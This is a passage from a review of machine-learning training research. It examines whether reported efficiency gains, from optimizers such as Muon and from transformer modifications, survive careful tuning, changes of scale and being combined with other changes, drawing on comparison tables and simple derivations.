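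The optimizers that did best, including Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each one separately. But their advantage shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon no longer beat AdamW on standard benchmarks, averaging 66.98 to AdamW's 67.15. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though this is well beyond the sizes tested.

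A team merging findings at that scale might count on Muon for 2× and on four other changes for 1.1× each, and so expect 2.9× in total. Even if every gain multiplied perfectly, it would get only 1.6×.

### Muon under stricter tests

The strongest reply to this scepticism is that Muon keeps beating AdamW when researchers tune both carefully. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the optimizer, claimed that it learned over 30% more efficiently from the same data. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that the update has roughly equal strength in every direction, instead of letting a few dominate.

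The decline that Wen and colleagues found may itself come from poor tuning, this time of Muon at larger sizes. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tuned Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they adjusted the learning rate by a rule suited to each optimizer and reduced weight decay in proportion to the model's width. All three optimizers then stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

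The tuning in the earlier study fits this explanation. As models grew, Wen and colleagues retuned AdamW's weight decay, but for Muon they adjusted only the learning rate, because its other settings had not seemed to need retuning at small sizes. Qiu and colleagues also point out that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. A slightly poor setting for either optimizer can therefore create or hide an entire speedup.

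Some of the original researchers later found a way to keep more of the advantage. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again measured a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. When they replaced its weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed, the gain rose to 20–30%, and it grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model also ended with a loss 0.04 lower than its AdamW counterpart, but the researchers picked the settings for both by hand.

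Other estimates for ordinary Muon vary widely. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that it needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW, a speedup of 1.11× to 1.18×. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a compute saving of 1.55×. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives the 2× figure as the approximate gain.

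Improvements to Muon have also been measured against weak baselines. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposed reducing Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls, and reported that this version reached ordinary Muon's best loss in fewer steps. Xin repeated the comparison in *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), using very small models with between 1.9 and 15 million parameters used for each token. When both versions used the same settings, the new one saved 1.52× in compute at the smallest size. The saving fell to 1.03× after Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each version.

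The shared settings made weight decay several times too strong for models this small. The new version applies only 73% as much decay over a run, so the mistake affected it less. Another way of reducing the decay might have looked just as good.

A small gain remained after tuning, and the new version did better in all four pairs of runs with matching seeds. The share of the improvement in loss that remained rose from 10% to 21% as models grew eightfold, though Xin had only one run per setting at the two larger sizes. The shared settings came from a rule used for MAI-Base-2, a far larger Microsoft model, and fitted the smallest models worst. The drop of about 90% in the gain therefore can't be used to estimate how much other published gains would shrink.

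Muon's advantage over AdamW can also depend on whether the comparison fixes the amount of data or the training time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 candidate settings for each optimizer and trained small language and vision models with five matched seeds. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal training time, AdamW did 3–7% better on the language models, measured by loss averaged over the whole run. Their version of Muon spent more than half of its training time on the optimizer's own calculations. Faster code and larger models can make this share much smaller, so the result mainly shows that an optimizer that needs less data may not need less time.

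Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested Muon at a much larger scale in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens with Muon and again with AdamW. At the same batch size, Muon had the lower training loss and scored better on average in mathematics (82.5 against 79.7), slightly better in commonsense reasoning, and the same in coding. In a 72-billion-parameter model, with twice AdamW's batch size, Muon did better in coding (63.5 against 59.0) but worse in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). Muon's advantage was clearest with very large batches, where AdamW got worse and Muon kept training well.

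They did not tune each optimizer separately at these sizes. They gave both the same weight decay and set Muon's learning rate by matching the typical size of its updates to AdamW's. Qiu and colleagues think this rule is wrong for Muon, so the comparison may understate Muon's benefit. Muon did better both in carefully tuned tests at small scale and in comparisons without separate tuning at large scale, but no test here combines careful tuning with large scale.

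Companies have used Muon for expensive training runs. Moonshot used a variant for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. Bresnu, Veldurthi and colleagues (2026) used it for Arcee's Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, and Xin reports that Microsoft used it for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion. Companies would be unlikely to risk such runs on an optimizer that had failed their own tests. These models show that Muon works at that size, but without matching AdamW runs, we can't tell whether it sped up training.

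A lower loss after the main stage of training may also not last through fine-tuning, which is further training on more specific data. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with each optimizer and then fine-tuned. Once the first stage had used enough data, the AdamW models performed better after fine-tuning, and larger models needed fewer tokens per parameter for this to happen.

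## Whether gains carry over to other code, tasks and model sizes

A gain can hold up across repeated runs and against a well-tuned baseline, and still disappear when another team adopts the change. The new team has its own code, often cares about different tasks, and usually trains a larger model. Combined changes can therefore improve a model by less than the sum of their separate gains, even when none of them interfere with each other.

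### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

By 2021, researchers had published many modifications of the transformer, but the most widely used language models contained few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why by re-implementing the modifications in the codebase of Google's T5 language model and comparing each with the same baseline. Their main results cover 51 variants. Some changed a single component, such as the activation function (a simple non-linear step inside each layer) or the normalization (which keeps the model's internal signals at a steady size). Others made the model deeper, shared parameters between layers or replaced large parts of the architecture.

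The baseline was a model with 223 million parameters, made up of an encoder that reads a text and a decoder that writes one. Narang and colleagues trained each variant to fill in missing stretches of web text, using 34 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on language understanding (a set of tests called SuperGLUE), news summarization and answering questions from memory. Separately, they trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

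To keep the comparison fair, the researchers matched each variant to the baseline in either parameters or arithmetic operations. They could not always do this closely. For example, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, has so few parameters that they let it use about four times as many operations. Nearly all variants kept the baseline's training settings. To measure run-to-run variation, the researchers trained every variant five times for the first eighth of the main training stage, at which point the baseline's loss had a standard deviation of 0.005. Each variant had only one full run, so differences of about 0.01 in the final loss mean little.

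Only 15 of the 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline, and only seven beat it by more than 0.03. Narang and colleagues repeated almost all of the comparisons with a second baseline. Their main baseline uses the distance between words, while the second learns a separate marker for each position in the text. The table gives some results with both baselines. A positive number means a lower loss than the baseline's.

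| Modification | What it does | Gain, main baseline | Gain, second baseline | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Lets one signal scale another in the activation function | +0.049 | +0.059 | 101% |
| RMSNorm | Simplifies the normalization | +0.017 | +0.009 | 105% |
| Tied decoder embeddings | Shares token values within the decoder, but not with the encoder | +0.011 | −0.006 | 102% |
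| Mixture of experts | Sends each token to a few of many sub-networks | +0.053 | +0.019 | 91% |
| Switch Transformer | Simplifies the mixture of experts | +0.080 | +0.090 | 91% |
| Mixture of softmaxes | Blends several predictions of the next token | +0.017 | +0.022 | 64% |
| Product key memory | Looks up stored values in a large table | +0.040 | +0.044 | 7% |
| Evolved Transformer | Uses an architecture found by automated search | −0.025 | −0.025 | 88% |
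| Dynamic convolution | Mixes nearby tokens with a sliding filter | −0.209 | −0.173 | 76% |
| Universal Transformer | Applies one layer repeatedly | −0.215 | −0.246 | 25% |

Many of the changes that helped were small, such as RMSNorm and gated activations (SwiGLU and similar variants). Others made the model slower or much larger. The Switch Transformer, for example, has five times as many parameters as the baseline, although it uses only some of them for each token. Apart from the small changes, most of those that helped came from people who had worked in the same codebase. These include the mixture of experts, the Switch Transformer and some versions of the Synthesizer, which adds learned patterns to attention.

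Besides sharing a codebase, these successful changes came from work by people who co-wrote the retest. Noam Shazeer proposed the gated activations and co-invented the mixture of experts, William Fedus led the work on the Switch Transformer, and Yi Tay led the work on the Synthesizer. The code may have suited these changes, or the people running the test may have known best how to make them work.

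The second baseline differs from the first in only one part, but several results changed. The gains from all five gated activations stayed about the same. The gain from the mixture of experts fell by nearly two thirds, and three small gains, including that from tied embeddings, became small losses. A change can therefore fail to transfer even within one codebase, though some of the small reversals may be noise.

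Most of the successful changes helped on all the tasks, but some of the others had mixed results. The Evolved Transformer matched the baseline in translation and beat it on SuperGLUE, but scored 10.76 on summarization, compared with the baseline's 17.78. Testing it only on translation would not have revealed this drop.

### Why so few changes helped

Narang and colleagues considered several explanations. They doubted that their codebase was too unusual, because a co-inventor of the transformer had written its transformer code. The code also came close to a translation result from the original transformer paper, scoring 25.52 against 25.8. They thought their tasks covered the main uses of the transformer. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check their code for mistakes, and the six who replied all found it correct.

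They also doubted that unsuitable settings were to blame. They thought a truly useful change should work without much retuning, and that if settings were the problem, a few more of the modifications should have happened to work with the settings used. That left the explanation they found plausible, that transformer modifications often do not transfer between implementations and applications.

But this argument by elimination overlooks the possibility that some of the original gains may never have been real, because of lucky runs or weak baselines. To tell whether a gain was never real or just didn't carry over to T5's code, someone would have to rerun the modification in its inventors' code. Narang and colleagues advised future inventors to test their ideas in several unrelated codebases, but they tested the modifications in only one. Their experiments show that most of the published gains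 did not appear in T5's code, but not whether those gains had existed elsewhere.

One test of the objection about settings used the Universal Transformer. After an eighth of the training, its loss was 2.40, against the baseline's 2.182. Only two of 25 other configurations improved on that loss, and the better one reached 2.265. Both made the model slightly larger and cut the number of times it repeats its layer from 16 to 2, which removes much of what makes it a Universal Transformer.

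This supports their position less than it may seem to. Retuning didn't bring the Universal Transformer level with the baseline, but it closed 62% of the gap. The Evolved Transformer finished only 0.025 behind the baseline, so it would have needed a much smaller improvement. The shared settings also came from T5, so they probably suited the baseline better than they suited the modifications, and the optimizer tests have shown how much this can matter. The objection is therefore reasonable for modifications that came close to the baseline, but it seems very unlikely that a better learning rate would have closed dynamic convolution's gap of 0.209.

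Changes developed in other codebases can also work in T5's. *Primer* (2021) presents a modified transformer that an automated search found in a different codebase. When moved to T5's code and trained with about ten times the compute used in the search, it was at least 1.8 times as efficient as an ordinary transformer on two text datasets. Its efficiency advantage also grew as training continued.

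By 2026, some of the surviving modifications had become standard. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes SwiGLU and RMSNorm as parts of the community's standard design, and names Llama, Qwen and Mistral among the models that use it. Mixtures of experts are common in the largest models. A laboratory that starts from a current recipe therefore already has these gains and can't get them again.

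Even an accepted improvement does not always give the same gain. Gundlach and colleagues found that rotary encoding, now the usual way to represent word positions, made training 44% more efficient than the original transformer's method. They contrast this with the 70% gain in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, but consider their result consistent with an earlier estimate of 10–30%. They expect the gain to depend on how much text the model reads at once, which was only 128 tokens in their experiments.

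### When a gain depends on compute

Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain of a change as a function of compute, f(C), rather than as the single number used so far. A model trained in the old way with compute C performs as well as one trained in the new way with compute C/f(C). If f is constant, a test at any size gives the gain at every size. Otherwise, a laboratory has to know how f varies before it can predict the gain in a large model.

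Suppose that the reducible loss is A·C^−a with the old method and B·C^−b with the new one. The two methods perform equally well when:

A·C^−a = B·(C/f)^−b

Solving for the gain gives:

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents a and b are equal, the gain is the same at any amount of compute. If the new method has the larger exponent, its gain grows with compute for as long as the two formulas hold.

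Gundlach and colleagues measured these exponents for LSTMs and transformers on web text. Their transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and their LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They chose learning rates separately for each architecture and adjusted them for model size. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so the gain grows in proportion to C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

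By contrast, the combined gain from four later changes to the transformer changed little with compute. Gundlach and colleagues also trained an older-style transformer without these changes, the same four whose joint removal did less harm than expected. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. Taken literally, this small difference would make the gain grow by about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute, but Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as constant. They did not scale up each of the four changes separately, so a growing gain from one could have offset a shrinking gain from another. Replacing an older optimizer, SGD, with AdamW also brought a roughly constant gain.

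Their other important example is a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and supplies only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. The two rules give similar results for small models but different results for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules using published formulas instead of measuring it, and they don't know how many developers had followed the older rule.

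They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023:

| Source of improvement since the LSTM | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 352× |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

Measured in doublings, the first two sources account for 88% of the total, or a little over ten of nearly twelve. The transformer alone accounts for 72%. Ho and colleagues, who gave the transformer a single gain of 7.2×, had put its share of progress at about 20%. The reconstructed total is also 6.5 times smaller than their 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues think the difference could come from better data, many small innovations, or errors in their own exponents.

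Those errors could be large, because the final models used tens of thousands of times as much compute as the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the curve's other coefficient fixed, which changes the predicted losses for the small models too, the total gain ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two main innovations still accounted for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale in every case, so that finding is more reliable than any estimate of the total.

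The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponent. In one of their tests, an LSTM with the dropout that Melis and colleagues had recommended reached a loss of 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. Melis and colleagues had tuned their models carefully on small collections of text, where dropout helps prevent memorization, but that tuning did not carry over to abundant web text.

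A gain that grows with compute can also make progress look faster than it is. If a series of ever larger transformers all used the same mixture-of-experts design, their efficiency relative to LSTMs would appear to grow by about 63% a year, because more compute increases the transformer's advantage. Their efficiency relative to transformers without experts wouldn't grow at all if the design had a constant gain of 2×, as Gundlach and colleagues assume. Most of the apparent progress would therefore give a laboratory that already trains transformers no new improvement to merge.

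The constant 2× is doubtful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies in which the advantage of mixtures of experts grows with compute. One of them, *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), predicts a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 operations for a model that activates only 3.1% of its experts at a time. If this is right, Gundlach and colleagues understate how much of the field's progress depended on larger training runs.

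### How small tests mislead

Laboratories can't try every idea at full size, so they screen ideas on small models. If gains vary with compute, this screening will sometimes reject changes that would have helped larger models. *Review Residuals* (2026) tests a gate that controls how each layer updates the model's internal state. The ordinary design was better at 60 million parameters, but the gate was better at 590 million by a statistically significant margin. At a billion parameters, the gate lowered the loss by 0.016, but that comparison used three seeds and just missed the usual threshold for significance, so the upward trend needs a test on larger models.

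Small tests can also fail to show which of two good changes is better. *Kunlun* (2026) compares architectures for recommendation systems, which predict what users will choose. At the smallest size, the Kunlun architecture and a rival, InterFormer, both improved on the baseline by 0.31%. With 30 times as much computation, Kunlun's gain was 0.79% and InterFormer's was 0.50%.

Other changes help in small tests but lose their advantage at larger scale. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes this for models that learn from images and their captions. With the smallest training budget, keeping only the best-rated 10–20% of the data worked best, and keeping 40% worked worst. Less strict filters became better as the budget increased, by up to 20 times. A model with a small budget sees each good example only a few times, but one with a large budget must either repeat those examples, learning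 less from them each time, or use lower-quality data. For language models, Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) for the stronger claim that, with enough compute, not filtering at all is best.

A single small test can be badly misleading. Suppose one change has a gain of 1.5× at 10^18 operations, which falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. Another change makes the small model less efficient, at 0.9×, but its gain rises by 20% with every tenfold increase. A laboratory that tests both only at 10^18 operations will keep the first and discard the second. At 10^24 operations, the first has a gain of 0.8×, so it does harm, while the second has a gain of 2.7×.

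When a team merges changes, gains that shrink in larger models can look like interactions between the changes. If five changes each give a 1.1× gain in small models but two of them have no effect at full size, the merged recipe gains 1.33× instead of 1.61×, even if the changes don't interact. Testing each change alone in the large model would reveal the cause, but teams test on small models to avoid those runs.

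Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute can prevent researchers from discovering improvements as well as from using them. Forethought adds that gains that grow with scale eventually become hard to miss. Even a badly implemented transformer would easily beat an LSTM at 2026 scales. This is reassuring for very large effects, but most changes a laboratory considers merging have much smaller effects.

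### A retest at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the 2021 study with newer modifications and larger models. They tested 19 changes in a model with 1.2 billion parameters that already had SwiGLU and RMSNorm. Almost none of the changes had been in the earlier study, though GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU, had. Every run used the same 23 billion tokens and the same training settings, and compute per step stayed within 0.13% of the baseline's. They judged the models mainly by average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

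Three runs of the baseline with different seeds averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six of the changes scored more than two standard deviations above this average. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one false success 62% of the time. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, only Softpick and HybridNorm remained as improvements. Softpick sets weaker attention links between tokens to exactly zero, and HybridNorm places normalization differently in different parts of each layer. Five changes clearly made results worse.

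They then tested 12 of the changes in models with 3 billion parameters, alongside a new baseline of the same size. Three of the changes caused training to break down, including HybridNorm, which failed with all three seeds. Seven that had looked promising in the smaller model completed training.

| Change | Gain at 1.2 billion (percentage points) | Gain at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 0.93 | 0.95 |
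| HybridNorm | 0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Squared ReLU (from Primer) | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| Selective Attention | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| Selective Attention with QK-Norm | 0.23 | 1.18 |

All seven still helped in the larger model, and the two harmful changes that finished training still did harm. Zhao and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the smaller model to tell whether a change helps, but not to rank the helpful ones. Softpick went from first among the seven to sixth, and QK-Norm with GeGLU went from sixth to first. Each change was run only once at the larger size, so much of this reordering could be noise.

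The average gain of the seven changes more than doubled in the larger model, from 0.5 to 1.2 points. It should have shrunk, because most of the changes had been chosen for doing well in the smaller model. Some gains may really grow with model size, but the larger model's baseline also had only one run. If that run was unlucky, it raised all seven gains, as Thomas's baseline did.

The failures are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues deliberately did not retune anything. They point out that Softpick and QK-Norm helped without retuning, which shows that some changes don't need it. But other changes might have worked with better settings, and the three whose training broke down might have been stable with a lower learning rate. The shared codebase also could not accommodate the full design of HyperConnections, which adds extra channels between layers, so they tested a reduced version.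 That version made the smaller model worse, and training broke down in the larger one, but we can infer little about the full design from these results.

The choice of measure mattered too. Replacing the usual attention formula with sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. Zhao and colleagues warn that a ranking by loss would put this change close to the baseline. The higher loss would itself be a serious defect by Qiu and colleagues' rule of thumb that 2% of loss can be worth 40% of compute, but a 16-point drop in accuracy is far more than the loss alone would suggest.

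### What testing across sizes costs

One remedy is to test each change at several sizes and compare trends instead of single results. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public platform for doing this with new architectures. A contributor trains the new design and a baseline with five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, and fits a curve to each design's losses. If one run per budget is enough, the four smaller budgets together add only 44% to the compute needed for the largest.

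Retuning the new design greatly increases the computation needed for the test. The simplest version reuses the baseline's model size, learning rate and batch size, and needs one run per compute budget. A more thorough version tries four to six model sizes per budget. The most thorough also searches for the best learning rate and batch size at each model size. Trying every combination of four learning rates and four batch sizes would require 64 to 96 runs per budget. Judging a single change at all five budgets would then take roughly 10^22 operations, about as much as Gundlach and colleagues assume for a notable model of 2023.

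Wang and colleagues recommend inheriting the baseline's settings when the new design is similar to it. They then add a longer test, training a billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens. For the baseline, they tuned a model based on the design of Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The best learning rate was 3.6 times the rate they had predicted from shorter runs. Runs with lower learning rates looked better for most of the training and fell behind only at the end, when the learning rate declined. The whole search used about 11 times as much compute as one run with the final settings.

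The fitted curves did better at predicting loss. For models trained with up to about ten times the largest budget in the fit, the predictions were within 0.5% of the true loss. The prediction was 0.31% too high for the largest model of the Qwen3.5 design and 0.49% too low for the largest model of a rival design, OLMo 3. Because these errors are in opposite directions, they add up when a laboratory compares the two designs. By the same rule of thumb, the combined error of 0.8% is equivalent to about a 15% difference in compute, which is enough to hide a real gain of 1.1× or create the appearance of one where none exists.

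## Why real improvements overlap, conflict or depend on one another

Even gains that are real and carry over to a new recipe can shrink when researchers combine them. For example, Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9× from changes whose separate effects multiply to 21.7×. Changes interact because they act on the same model. They may remove the same error, shift each other's best settings or use up the same memory.

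Researchers first have to check that an interaction is real. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) tested whether removing some attention terms from a model changed the benefit of a data treatment. The models with and without those terms used the same random seed, but the code drew random numbers in a different order for each, so 53 of the 140 parameter blocks they had in common started with different values. The estimated interaction was −0.69. When the researchers copied the same starting values into both models, it became +0.07, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

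### Two remedies for the same weakness

Training estimates each update from a small sample of the data, so updates are noisy. Late in training, the noise keeps the parameters jittering around a good solution. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the jitter. Averaging the parameters from several recent points in training also shrinks it, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

In a simple model with one parameter x, the loss is ½hx² and each step changes x by −η(hx + noise), where η is the learning rate, h is the curvature of the loss and the noise has variance σ². For small steps, the noise eventually adds about ησ²/4 to the average loss. Cutting η to a tenth removes 90% of this excess. If averaging alone also removes 90%, the separate gains sum to 180%, but the two methods together can remove at most 100%.

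Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested this overlap on seven tasks, including translation and medical imaging. With a normal learning-rate schedule, averaging reached the target scores in 78% of the usual number of steps, but its lead shrank towards the end of training. They then trained a speech-recognition model with three schedules. Averaging helped a lot when the learning rate stayed constant or fell only by half, and very little when it fell to zero.

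Although averaging and learning-rate decay overlap, using averaging instead of decay gave worse results on every task except one, where scores varied widely. A team using both could therefore drop averaging with little loss of final quality, but it could not safely drop the decay.

### When two changes share a setting

One change can also leave another badly tuned. Learning rate and weight decay show how, because AdamW uses both in every update:

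W ← W − η(Ĝ + λW), where Ĝ = M/(√V + ε)

W is a block of parameters, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. M is a running average of the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), V is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The same update can be written as:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηĜ

At each step, weight decay shrinks the parameters by a fraction ηλ, so raising the learning rate η also strengthens the decay, even if the decay coefficient λ stays the same. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes 1/(ηλ) as roughly the number of steps over which AdamW averages its updates.

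In a long run, the shrinking and the updates reach a balance. Let w be the typical size of a parameter and u the typical size of Ĝ. If the updates are roughly perpendicular to the parameters, their squares add, and the balance requires:

w² = (1 − ηλ)²w² + η²u²

For small ηλ, this gives w ≈ u√(η/2λ). Each update then changes the parameters by a fraction ηu/w ≈ √(2ηλ) of their size. The ratio η/λ therefore determines how large the parameters are, and the product ηλ determines how fast they change relative to that size. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) also identifies the product as the main factor in this steady state, with smaller effects from the individual values.

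In *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models with many pairs of learning rate and weight decay. The best pair was a learning rate of 0.02 and a weight decay of 0.075. The other good pairs had almost identical final losses, and among them a higher weight decay went with a lower learning rate.

This can make two good changes cancel. If the best product ηλ is four times the baseline's, one team can get the full gain by quadrupling the learning rate η, and another by quadrupling the weight decay λ. Making both changes raises the product to 16 times the baseline's, which is four times too high. If that is as bad as the baseline's product, which is four times too low, the combined gain is zero. Doubling each setting instead would restore the gain, but it would be no larger than the gain from either change alone. After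 retuning, the changes are therefore redundant but no longer cancel.

The formula does not explain the shortfall in Thomas's experiment. His new learning rate multiplied the product ηλ by 3.5 and his new weight decay divided it by 10, yet each change seemed to help on its own. His models may also never have reached the steady state, which takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 250,000 with the old learning rate and the new, lower weight decay.

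Many other changes shift the best settings. *DGA-Muon* (2026) introduces a variant of Muon that needed different settings and a more gradual learning-rate schedule than NorMuon, the variant it was meant to improve on. According to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), the best schedule for AdamW depends on the batch size, the size of the model and dataset, and the length of training. A team that merges several changes without retuning may therefore see a shortfall that comes mostly from the settings rather than the changes themselves.

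### Older conflicts in image recognition

Some conflicts have a more specific cause. Three well-studied examples come from work on image classifiers between 2018 and 2020. Later researchers have qualified these findings or partly resolved the conflicts.

One is between dropout and batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. During training, dropout keeps each signal with probability p and divides the survivors by p, so that the average stays the same. During testing, it does nothing. Batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the current batch during training, but stored averages of them during testing. For a signal with mean c and variance v, dropout makes the two variances differ:

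variance in training = (c² + v)/p − c²

variance in testing = v

If c is zero and dropout removes half of the signals, the training variance is twice the testing variance. Batch normalization then divides test signals by a standard deviation 1.41 times their own, which shrinks them to 71% of their expected size. Later layers can amplify the error. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, measured the damage in four networks. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, averaged over five runs.

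| Network | No dropout | Half dropped before batch normalization | Same network, corrected averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet | 23.73% | 32.45% | 26.57% |
| ResNeXt | 17.78% | 19.04% | 18.24% |
| Wide ResNet | 19.17% | 21.08% | 20.70% |
| DenseNet | 22.58% | 31.45% | 26.98% |

For the last column, they ran the training images through the finished network with dropout off and recalculated the stored averages, changing no other parameters. This undid between 20% and 67% of the damage. The original batch normalization paper had suggested that the method makes dropout unnecessary because both prevent overfitting. That redundancy could explain why dropout adds no benefit, but not why recalculating the averages undoes so much of the damage.

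The order of the layers matters too. Li and colleagues applied dropout only after the last batch normalization, which lowered the error of three large networks on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, by about 0.2 percentage points. *How to Use Dropout Correctly on Residual Networks with Batch Normalization* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2023) recommends a slightly different position, between the last batch normalization and the last weight layer of a residual branch. A residual branch is a side path whose output the network adds back to its main signal. Most current language models avoid this conflict because their normalization uses only the current input and stores no averages.

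Label smoothing can conflict with distillation, in which a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible answer. With K classes and a smoothing strength of α, label smoothing trains a model to give the correct class a probability of 1 − α + α/K instead of 1, and each wrong class α/K instead of 0. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that this could improve the teacher but produce a worse student. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had an error rate of 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing in the teacher's training lowered the teacher's error rate to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%.

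They traced this to lost information. A teacher trained without label smoothing might give a photo of a toy poodle a small probability of being a miniature poodle and almost none of being a fish, and the student can learn from these probabilities which classes look alike. Label smoothing pushes the teacher to treat all wrong classes the same. The digit experiment also replaced dropout, but another experiment varied only the smoothing, and in that one students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes did worse.

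Others have disputed how general this conflict is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) found no harm to students and concluded that the teacher's accuracy matters more. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) found that the result depends on temperature, a setting that evens out the teacher's probabilities. At higher temperatures, students whose teachers were trained with label smoothing mixed up similar classes, and distillation became ineffective. Whether the two changes conflict therefore depends on a third setting, and testing them together at only one temperature could miss the conflict.

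Whether changes conflict can also depend on what researchers measure. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models, and Mixup trains a model on blends of two images with blended labels. Each alone improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) found that adding Mixup to three kinds of ensemble made them more accurate but worse calibrated.

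Together, Mixup and ensembling lower a model's confidence too much. Suppose a model is 90% confident but right only 80% of the time, so its confidence is 10 points too high. If Mixup lowers confidence by 8 points and an ensemble lowers it by 7, either one alone nearly fixes the problem, but both together lower confidence to 75%, which is 5 points too low. The reductions in confidence add up, but the calibration error falls by only 5 points, not 15.

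Wen and colleagues fixed this by applying Mixup only to classes on which the model was overconfident. On ImageNet, the ensemble alone had 77.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 2.0%. With ordinary Mixup, these were 77.5% and 2.1%, and with the selective version, 77.4% and 1.5%. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) improved both measures by using a different image alteration for each member of the ensemble. The original finding of a conflict seems to have held up, and *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (2024) cites two studies that found it.

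### Adding standard tricks to a plain recipe

A more recent case comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a program called a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. By 2025, researchers who trained small models this way were using many tricks to keep training stable. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked whether these tricks were necessary.

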